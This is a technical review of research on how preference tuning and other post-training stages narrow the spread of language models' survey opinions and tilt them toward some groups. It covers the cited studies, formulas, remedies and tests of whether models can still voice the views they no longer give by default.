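"Base" and "tuned" are the two models' log-odds of answering yes. "Direction" is 1 if group L says yes more often than a comparison group R, and −1 if it says yes less often. The coefficient k is the sharpening power, with 1 meaning no sharpening, and b is the push toward L's side. The constant a is a push toward yes on every question. To separate it from b, the questions must be worded so that yes is sometimes L's answer and sometimes R's. With a set to 0, the sharpened model in the example has k = 20 and b = 0, while the other has k = 1 and b = 3.

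The coefficients follow from the training formula. If the reward gap on each question is c × base + d × direction, then at the optimum the sharpening is k = 1 + c/β and the lean is b = d/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty therefore increases both, even if the raters' opinions stay the same.

SimBench's mediation analysis measures only how varied the answers are, whereas this regression also measures which answer gained. But the regression needs many questions, because training also changes individual answers for reasons unrelated to either effect. Suppose these other changes have a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds. If the directions are balanced and unrelated to the base model's answers, the standard error of b is about 0.6 with 25 questions and 0.3 with 100. A push of 1, enough to raise an answer's probability from 50% to 73%, would be hard to detect with 25 questions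 and fairly clear with 100.

Several things can go wrong:

- If the base model takes L's side 55% of the time on every question, sharpening and a push toward L have identical effects. The questions should include about as many on which the base model favours R.
- Base models often have log-odds close to zero, where noise matters most. With 100 sampled replies and a true share of 55%, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2, as large as the log-odds themselves. Such noise pulls k toward zero. If the base model's answers also correlate with L's side, part of the sharpening then shows up in b as a false lean.
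- A tuned model that gives the same answer in every reply has infinite log-odds. Option-letter probabilities avoid this, and so does a logistic regression on the reply counts if enough questions still show some variation.
- Groups overlap. A push toward young people can look like a push toward liberals, and the regression can't say which group's opinions the raters shared.

Even a precise estimate of b shows only what changed between two models. To establish the cause, researchers would have to vary the training, for example by training one model on deliberately one-sided preferences.

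### Opinions in the reward model

Lean may be easier to see in the reward model, before reinforcement learning has concentrated the answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* recorded the rewards that seven open-source reward models gave to each option of each survey question. It then took the exponential of each reward and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This gives the same answer distribution as optimal training with β = 1, starting from a reference model with no preference among the options. A reward gap of 0.3 between two options becomes a 57 to 43 split, which is far easier to compare with human groups than the 95 to 5 split that a tuned model would produce from the same gap at β = 0.1.

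On 493 questions from Pew's surveys, the seven models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the groups was 0.67 over all groups, 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. A second test used questions from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their feedback on the replies. Alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the reward model, and it varied more by model than by group.

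Those groups differ from the liberal, well-educated and wealthy ones that OpenAI's tuned models resembled. The two results don't conflict, because they come from different models. But the spread of each group's answers may also explain part of the ranking, as it does for other models with near-uniform answers. People with incomes under $30,000 were among the best represented, and their answers were the most evenly divided of any income group.

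An analyst can avoid this problem by regressing each question's reward gap directly on the base model's log-odds and the group direction. This gives estimates of c and d, and dividing them by β predicts the effect of training.

This prediction depends on the size of the reward gap. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimum gives the preferred answer 62% with a gap of 0.05 and 99% with a gap of 0.5. Two reward models with the same preference rankings can therefore leave very different amounts of spread, although *Reward Model Perspectives* states that they will produce the same trained model.

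### Where diversity falls

The reward formula can't explain what happens before preference tuning starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tracked diversity through successive 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. They tested 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics, and generated 16 replies to each prompt.

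The models belong to three lines. Think models learn to reason before answering by imitating about 2.3 million examples from two other models. Instruct models answer directly and learn from a wider range of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. RL-Zero models skip the imitation and DPO stages. Diversity of meaning is the average distance between numerical representations of two replies. The table shows how much each stage changes it, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

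| Line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity happened before training on any preference data. A model trained to imitate a narrow set of examples produces similarly narrow outputs, so DPO had little diversity left to remove. DPO removed much more in the Instruct line.

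Instruct training starts from the Think model that has already gone through imitation. Its 38-point loss is measured from the base model, but the step itself raised diversity from 38% to 62%. The lines therefore differ in starting point as well as in data, so Karouzos and colleagues write that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data. All the models also come from the same family and are the same size.

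Suppressing the reasoning at inference time didn't restore the diversity. For tasks with correct answers, part of the loss came from removing errors. Among correct replies only, less than 10% of the decline remained on one set of coding problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Survey opinions have no errors to remove, so this can't explain a loss of diversity in them.

The PRISM prompts are the closest to survey opinions, and on them the Think line lost 78% of its diversity of meaning. Yet a classifier that looks for contradictions still found more contradiction than agreement among the Think replies, while it found more agreement than contradiction among the Instruct replies. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think model was expressing different positions or contradicting itself. They also acknowledge that they can detect a narrower distribution but "cannot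 determine which perspectives are lost". A model could keep its varied wording and drop one side of a debate, or repeat itself closely and still represent both sides.

Putting survey questions to the same checkpoints and fitting the regression at each stage would help to settle this, but the sampling settings would have to change. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and drew only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. If the temperature is applied before this cutoff, as is usual, an answer to a two-option question that originally had more than about 85% of the probability would appear every time.

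### An early defence of RLHF

Before OpenAI published its report on GPT-4, some researchers doubted that RLHF specifically was to blame for mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-002 had learned from highly rated examples, while text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 concentrated on 97, but text-davinci-003 didn't. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

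Conjecture also argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF's penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far entropy can fall, while training on examples usually has no such penalty.

The stage study supports part of this, since imitation caused most of the damage in the Think line. But the penalty is too weak to stop a model from collapsing onto an answer that a modest majority of raters prefers. On a two-option question where the reference model is evenly split, becoming completely certain incurs a penalty of β log 2, or 0.07 at β = 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, certainty in that answer raises the expected reward by 0.20.

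A few prompts about random numbers are also poor evidence about opinions, since the same model, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option in the Pew surveys. A commenter on the post objected that entropy measured token by token can miss sameness in whole texts, such as poems that vary in their words but always take the same form. The authors later added a note that the GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF. They maintained only that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than other fine-tuning.

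### Whether the direction of the penalty matters

Another possible cause is the form of the penalty. The usual choice, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the reverse divergence, and KL(π₀ ‖ π) is the forward one. Lambert gives the textbook account, in which minimising a reverse divergence tends to settle on one peak of a target distribution, while minimising a forward one tends to cover all of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore attributes the collapse to the reverse divergence and treats the forward one as the ideal remedy. In experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a reverse penalty led to a single style of solution and a forward penalty to several.

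GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. The textbook account applies when a model is too simple to match its target, they argue, but a language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks under either divergence. What matters is the target that the reward and the penalty jointly define. With a forward penalty, it is

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. This target can be concentrated too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the probability outside the best answer is at most β(1 − π₀(best))/Δ, where Δ is the smallest reward gap between the best answer and any other.

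Numbers show how much each side has right. The reference model here is again evenly split between two answers.

| Raters' majority | Reverse, β = 0.1 | Forward, β = 0.1 | Reverse, β = 0.01 | Forward, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 60% | 98% | 89% |
| 60% | 98% | 89% | over 99.9999% | 99% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 97% | over 99.9999% | 99.6% |

The forward penalty leaves the minority answer a much larger share, because that share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. But at β = 0.01 even the forward penalty turns a 60% majority into near-certainty, and it doesn't reproduce the raters' split in any row. The direction of the penalty also doesn't affect which answer leads in these examples, so it doesn't explain lean.

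The experiments with forward penalties mostly concern mathematics and code, where every correct answer gets the same reward. Under both penalties, correct answers therefore keep the same proportions at the optimum as in the reference model. If models trained with the two penalties produce different numbers of solution styles, the difference probably arises during training, before the models reach the optimum.

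Part of the dispute is about what causes the loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining when there is no penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum leaves every answer some probability. That probability can be tiny. In the 80% row, with the usual penalty and β = 0.1, it is one in a million for the minority answer. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, for giving too little weight to diversity. All of these positions are compatible with the same formula.

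Olmo's reinforcement learning had no penalty, yet RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, and the Think line regained a little diversity. Either training stopped well short of the optimum or many different replies earned the same reward. Neither explanation would necessarily hold for rewards based on opinions.

### Remedies that restore spread

Xiao and colleagues looked for a training objective whose optimum reproduces the raters' split. They call this preference matching, and it requires

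π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where the sum covers all possible answers. They show that adding −log π(y) to the reward achieves this and that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, nothing else does. On average, −log π(y) is the entropy, so the model earns a bonus for variety with a weight of exactly 1. The reference model drops out.

In practice, the pure version produced unnatural text. Perplexity, which is higher when each token is less predictable, rose from about 7 with standard RLHF to 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, and from 5.5 to 7.2 for Llama 2 7B. The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over meaningless strings, which vastly outnumber meaningful replies. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to replies to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

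They measured success by generating pairs of replies and computing the KL divergence between the language model's preference within each pair and the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This shows a closer match with the reward model, but it implies a closer match with a population only if the raters represent that population and the reward model has learned their preferences correctly.

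Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two things that the usual penalty combines. The divergence equals the cross-entropy H(π, π₀) = −Σ π(y) log π₀(y), which is large when the trained model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy H(π). Their Soft Preference Learning gives each its own weight and maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

The optimum is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α). Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF, while α = 1 removes the amplification of the majority. Compared with the standard optimum, all log-odds shrink by a factor of β/α. For a single-token answer, this is the same as raising the temperature of the standard RLHF model to α/β. The two differ for longer replies, because ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, which soon produces nonsense.

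The tax and trade questions show what such a remedy can and can't do. With β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 1 changes the shares on L's side as follows:

| Raters | α | Tax question | Trade question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% take L's side on both | 0.1 | 96% | 94% |
| 57% take L's side on both | 1 | 58% | 57% |
| 59% take the model's favoured side | 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 59% take the model's favoured side | 1 | 60% | 40% |

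The spread returns in both cases. The lean toward L shrinks but remains on both questions, because it comes from the raters. Preference matching would give similar results, with 57% on both questions when the raters side with L.

Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B with this method and others with DPO. In chat, this method gave a better balance between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature, on all nine combinations of measures. Its models were also better calibrated on factual multiple-choice questions, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often they were right. The best results came from values of α between β and 1.

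They suggest that noise in the ratings is one reason for stopping short of 1. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the datasets, and much of this disagreement is probably random. Reproducing the random part would make a model's answers worse without benefiting any minority. A careless rating can't be told apart from a sincere minority opinion in a single comparison, so developers who want proportional answers to contested questions need to know which questions are contested.

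GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy with a different target, adjusting the rewards so that all answers above a chosen quality threshold become equally likely. That suits searching for several good solutions, but on a survey question it would give a view held by 5% of people the same probability as one held by 60%.

### Training on survey distributions

Developers can also train a model directly on a population's answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* does this with SubPOP, a dataset that pairs survey questions with the answer distributions of demographic groups. The model learns to predict a named group's distribution instead of finding the answer with the highest reward.

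A natural loss for this task is KL(group ‖ model), which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If 60% of the group answer yes, the loss is lowest when the model answers yes 60% of the time, and no setting of β turns that majority into near-certainty. Training on this loss changes both spread and lean. Suppose group L takes its own side 80% of the time on the tax and trade questions. Training on L's answers would move the model's rate of taking L's side from 55% on tax and 45% on trade to 80% on both. Normalized entropy would fall from 0.99 to 0.72, and the model would lean toward L on each question. Both changes would make the model a better simulation of L.

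In Ziaei's study, extra training on survey data brought Tülu 3's answers closer to people's but made them less varied, so a smaller distance after such training doesn't guarantee that spread has improved. A model's success at predicting the answers of named groups also doesn't show how it answers when the prompt names no group.

The same idea works with reinforcement learning if the target distribution is known. *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often each outcome appears among a model's sampled replies and rewards the model for bringing these frequencies closer to the target, measuring the distance by a divergence taken in either direction. This resembles Jang and colleagues' proposal to reward groups of answers together. MaD-RL needs a population's answer distribution for every training question, which surveys provide for some contested questions but not for most requests people make of an assistant.

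## Testing whether the missing views can still be drawn out

Retraining a model to restore the spread of its answers may be unnecessary if it can still produce the missing views on request. Its default answers, the ones it gives when the prompt names no group or viewpoint, don't show whether it can. Suppose two models always answer yes by default to a question that 40% of people answer no. When a researcher tells them to answer as an opponent would, one says no and gives the usual reasons, while the other still says yes. No calculation on their default answers can distinguish the two models, because those answers are identical.

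Three further tests ask for the missing view directly:

- **Answering as a group member.** The researcher tells the model to be, for example, a Republican, collects many individual answers, and compares their distribution with the real group's.
- **Stating a group's distribution.** The model gives the percentages, as in a verbalized distribution.
- **Recognizing a view.** The researcher describes a viewpoint and asks which of several answers fits it.

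A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Individual answers and stated percentages

Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish emulation, in which a model produces individual answers, from estimation, in which it gives the percentages. They ran both tests on their three matched pairs, using 59 four-option questions from a September 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. The seven conditions were the general public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

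When giving individual answers, the models did not see the survey's options. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already said, for instance, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were told to answer as a person with that attribute. Each model gave 100 free-text answers per question, and another language model sorted them into the survey's options. Its sorting matched a human annotator's in 74% of the 200 cases checked.

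The table shows the average error over the seven conditions.

| Model | Individual answers, total variation | Individual answers, Wasserstein | Stated percentages, total variation | Stated percentages, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
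| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models did better on individual answers in all seven conditions and by both measures, but the post-trained models stated more accurate percentages in the two larger pairs.

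The two 7B models nearly tied overall, but the post-trained model was better at estimating the general public's answers and worse at estimating those of very conservative people, a group far from the centre. For the general public, its stated percentages had a total variation error of 0.175, compared with 0.235 for the base model. For very conservative people, its error was 0.370, compared with 0.268 for the base model.

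Although the base models led on individual answers, they beat a uniform guess by total variation in only 11 of 21 combinations of model and condition. By Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20, so their answers were usually close to the right options even when the exact shares were wrong.

The post-trained Olmo 3 32B is the clearest case of a model that has information about views it doesn't produce. Its error more than doubles when it answers as individuals instead of stating percentages. Part of the gap may simply come from exposure to the survey results in training, since they were public long before developers trained these models. That exposure would help a model state percentages more than it would help it answer as one person.

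### Distances between groups

A model that answers as a group member should also keep the groups the right distance apart. To test this, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the groups in each of the 15 pairs formed by the six named groups, once with the human answers and once with the model's. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, to see whether the groups furthest apart among people are also furthest apart in the model, and the average ratio, to see whether the model's distances are too small or too large.

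| Pair | Correlation, base | Correlation, post-trained | Ratio, base | Ratio, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The post-trained models' answers vary little, yet they put the groups about twice as far apart as people do. This is possible because variety within groups and distance between groups can change in opposite directions. Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of one and 40% of the other say yes.

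| Answers | Yes in each group | Distance between groups | Entropy within groups | Entropy of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 70% of the human difference | 57% and 43% | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Twice the human difference | 70% and 30% | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Each group's majority answer only | 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

In the bottom row, nobody disagrees with their own group, and the groups are five times as far apart as real groups. The pooled answers still split evenly, as they do among people, so a researcher who looked only at them would find nothing wrong.

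The bottom row also shows that exaggerated distances between groups can arise without stereotypes in the model. When the groups' leading answers differ, concentrating each group's responses on its leading answer is enough to produce them. When the groups share a leading answer, concentration makes them more alike, as sharpening did with the imaginary groups L and M.

The ratios for the base models are probably too high because of sampling noise. Two samples of 80 replies from the same even distribution over four options differ by about 0.11 on average by chance, and about 80% of the base models' replies were usable. This noise is much smaller when answers are concentrated. The correlations should also be treated cautiously, because the 15 distances come from only six groups and aren't independent. The base and post-trained models in the 32B pair are nearly level.

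Other results are less favourable. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that in political opinion, moral reasoning and website ratings, how much human subgroups disagree correlates weakly or negatively with how much a model's answers diverge when it plays those subgroups. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that economic attitudes are strongly sorted by party, which may make the order of the groups easier to reproduce.

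### Variation within and between simulated individuals

People in the same group also differ from one another, and one person may answer the same question differently on two occasions. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to separate these kinds of variation in open models with 7 billion parameters. They created 150 simulated people per model by adding different text to the prompt or raising the temperature. They then asked each one twice which colour it associated with each of 199 words.

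If everyone shares the same underlying associations, two answers from one person will differ about as much as answers from two people. Among human participants, a person's two answers were closer together than the answers of different people, so individuals did hold different associations. Murthy and colleagues measure this by taking the absolute difference between within-person and between-person variation for each person, dividing by √2 and averaging. People scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that. Preference-tuned models scored about the same as or lower than their untuned counterparts, except for the Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature.

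However, a low score can't show that the simulated individuals have become more alike. One person's two answers may by chance be much closer together or further apart than average, and taking the absolute value stops these deviations from cancelling. The score is therefore above zero even when everyone draws from the same varied distribution, and a general loss of variety lowers it. This may be why unrelated or scrambled sentences in the prompt raised the score more than descriptions of a person did.

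Their other experiment gives better evidence. Simulated people judged which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more similar to a third. A clustering model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one version of a concept. For human participants, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models were far below these values, and they generally showed no increase for politicians. Yet two simulated people agreed no more often than two real people, who agreed about half the time. The models' answers varied, but the variation didn't form distinct camps. Similarly, a 50-50 split on a survey question doesn't show whether there are distinct camps, because two equal, opposed camps and a population answering at random can both produce it.

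The study provides little evidence about how tuning changes a base model. It included just one base model, Llama 2 7B, which gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both sets of results. The remaining pairs compare models that had already learned to follow instructions with versions tuned on preferences that other AI models supplied.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) also tests no base models. It found that none of eight post-trained models matched the variety of human respondents, and that adding more simulated people from the same model didn't help. It leaves out base models on the grounds that they can't reliably follow an instruction to play a person. The interview transcripts that Grief-Albert and colleagues use partly avoid this problem, because continuing a text requires no instruction.

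### Training a model toward one side

None of these comparisons shows when or how a model loses a view. To investigate this, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately trained models toward one side and tested them during training. Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each dilemma offers two actions, which represent opposite poles of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

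For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, which makes 12 runs. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work and family. At each checkpoint they measured three things:

- how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no viewpoint
- on how many questions it followed an instruction to take either side, counting a question only if it succeeded for both
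- on how many questions it recognized which answer fits a described viewpoint, again for both sides

The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1, which in these runs learned to imitate the answers on one side.

| Stage | Default answers on the trained side | Follows both sides | Recognizes both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
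| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

By the end of training, the model picked the trained side on nearly every question, even when firmly instructed to pick the other. It did the same on topics left out of training.

The effect is milder in free text. When the same models had to argue for the opposite side in their own words, a judge model rated how far their text agreed with that side on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models still leaned toward the requested view, even though their multiple-choice answers suggested that they had lost it altogether. An analyst who has only multiple-choice results could easily mistake a fixed habit of choosing for the loss of a view.

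The way the researchers measured the answers doesn't explain the drop. They trained the models on whole sentences but tested them using the probabilities of the letters A and B, which had fallen close to zero in three runs. But in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, the models still followed both sides on at most 0.9% of questions.

A model can have an almost complete default lean without this loss. Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, varying the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The default lean was almost complete at every strength. With the strongest penalty, the model still followed both sides on more than 80% of questions, but with the weakest it did so on fewer than 25%.

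The model leaned toward the trained side by default even when the simulated raters disagreed. In runs with RLHF and the weakest penalty, it chose that side on 92% of questions when all raters agreed, 93% when a quarter dissented, and 70% when they split 55 to 45. This fits the training optimum, which can turn a modest majority into near-certainty.

### What recognition training restores

A model could fail to take the opposite side because it can't identify that side's answer, or because it can identify the answer but still gives its usual one. In these experiments, the models also failed to identify the matching answer on most of the questions where they failed to follow an instruction.

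Dierking and colleagues then trained the fully trained Llama models further, only to pick the answer that fits a described viewpoint. As the last row of the table shows, the models could follow both sides again, although most default answers stayed where the earlier training had put them. In one run, however, the default fell to 35% on the trained side. The free-text scores also recovered, but in another run only 21% of the free-text answers were still valid.

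The researchers don't claim that losing recognition caused the models to stop following instructions. The recognition prompts are worded much like the instructions to take a side, so practice on one may carry over to the other.

They repeated the experiment with Pew questions, replacing the cultural poles with either very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans or atheists and Protestants. They kept only questions on which more than 65% of one group took one side and more than 65% of the other group took the opposite side, which left 719 political questions and 97 religious ones.

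| Questions | Measure | Before training | After training toward one group | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Follows both groups | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Politics | Recognizes both groups | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion | Follows both groups | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| Religion | Recognizes both groups | 14% | 19% | 78% |

The default lean was strong again, at 93% on politics and 89% on religion, and recognition training barely changed it. But the model was a poor starting point, because it already gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the political questions and its recognition scores were below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each description. A model scores this low when it tends to give the same answer whichever group the prompt describes.

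On these questions, recognition rose during one-sided training while the ability to follow both groups fell, so the close link between the two on CDEval doesn't hold in general. Recognition training also raised both measures well above their starting values, so it must have done more than undo the damage. The recovery alone therefore can't prove that the missing views were there all along. The religious results come from 50 test questions, so one question changes them by two percentage points.

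### Prescribing how often each stance appears

Instructions help only if someone gives them. To control the default answers too, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each stance should appear. The training objective keeps the reward and the usual penalty of strength β, and adds a second penalty of strength γ for departing from the chosen distribution. If p(s) is the share of stance s under standard reward training and q(s) is its target, the optimum is proportional to

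p(s)^(1 − α) q(s)^α, where α = γ/(β + γ)

The formula changes only how often each stance appears. Answers that express the same stance keep the relative frequencies that reward training would have given them.

When the reference model assigns two answers equal probability and 60% of raters prefer one, standard training at β = 0.1 gives the preferred answer 98% of the probability. With a 60 to 40 target, that probability falls to 90% at γ = 0.1 and 68% at γ = 1.

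In a small trial with Llama 3 8B, the researchers rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target distribution for another. The rewarded side became more dominant, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The same judge model rated the stances in both training and evaluation.

The trial matched the target over all relevant questions together instead of on each one. A model could therefore meet an even target by always saying yes to half the questions and always saying no to the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural, since users ask many different questions. But a model that meets it exactly could still show no spread when measured question by question. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the method preserves the model's ability to take either side.

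### Released models

Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of one value, whereas ordinary post-training pursues many aims at once and includes examples from many points of view. They say they don't mean to describe deployed models. Also, not all of their starting models were base models, since GPT-4.1 mini had already gone through OpenAI's post-training.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the released base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In many of their tasks, the model sees several answers from one person and has to predict that person's next answer. Across 76 comparisons, the tuned model was significantly less accurate than its base in 35 and more accurate in 7. On general knowledge and reasoning tasks, the tuned models usually did as well or better, so they hadn't lost the general ability to learn from examples.

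The results for individual World Values Survey respondents show what kind of loss this was. The last two columns give the typical probability that the model assigned to a person's real answer, calculated as a geometric mean from the reported losses.

| Pair | Correct predictions, base | Correct predictions, tuned | Probability of the real answer, base | Probability of the real answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
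| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

The tuned models' best guesses were nearly as good as the base models'. In two of the pairs, though, the tuned model gave the real answer far too little probability whenever its guess was wrong. Tuning had mainly narrowed the spread of the model's predictions, while preserving most of what it could infer about the person. It reduced access much less than in the one-sided experiments.

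Sorensen and colleagues also collected more than 90 tasks, most with varied human or random answers. They trained the base models on some of these tasks and held out the rest for testing. On the held-out cross-national questions from Durmus and colleagues, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for Gemma was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 for the ordinary tuned version and 0.077 for the version trained on their tasks.

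### A single character or a general fall in entropy

Grief-Albert and colleagues consider two explanations for why post-trained models can describe a population that they can't imitate. The first is that post-training turns a base model, which can continue text by all kinds of people, into a single assistant character. That assistant then plays every simulated person, so an answer given as a Democrat is really an assistant's portrayal of a Democrat. The model can still state percentages, because a helpful assistant would report what it knows. The simpler explanation, which involves no character, is that post-training lowers the entropy of answers in general.

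Several findings fit both a model that answers as a single character and any model with low entropy. For example, the post-trained models' free-text answers shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as the base models' answers did, even at a temperature of 1.5.

Lower entropy explains the doubled distances between groups more easily than the idea that one character answers for everyone. A single character should make the groups more alike, unless it also exaggerates the roles it plays. The small losses of accuracy in the released models also suggest lower entropy, since sharpening a distribution does not change its most likely answer.

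Sharpening can't explain the one-sided experiments. Before training, telling the models to take the opposite side made the opposite answer the most likely one on most questions. Sharpening would have made that answer even more likely, but after training the models gave the other one. The training must therefore have changed the ranking of the answers, shifting the models' lean in a way that persists under instruction. This shift doesn't require a general assistant character, because the researchers trained the preference in directly.

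Questions on which two groups share a majority answer could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that in the base model 80% of one group and 60% of the other say yes. Sharpening with a power of 10 makes both groups nearly unanimous and shrinks the distance between them from 0.20 to 0.02. A character that acts out stereotypes would instead push the second group toward no and increase the distance. Grief-Albert and colleagues average their distances over all questions, so their results don't show which happens.
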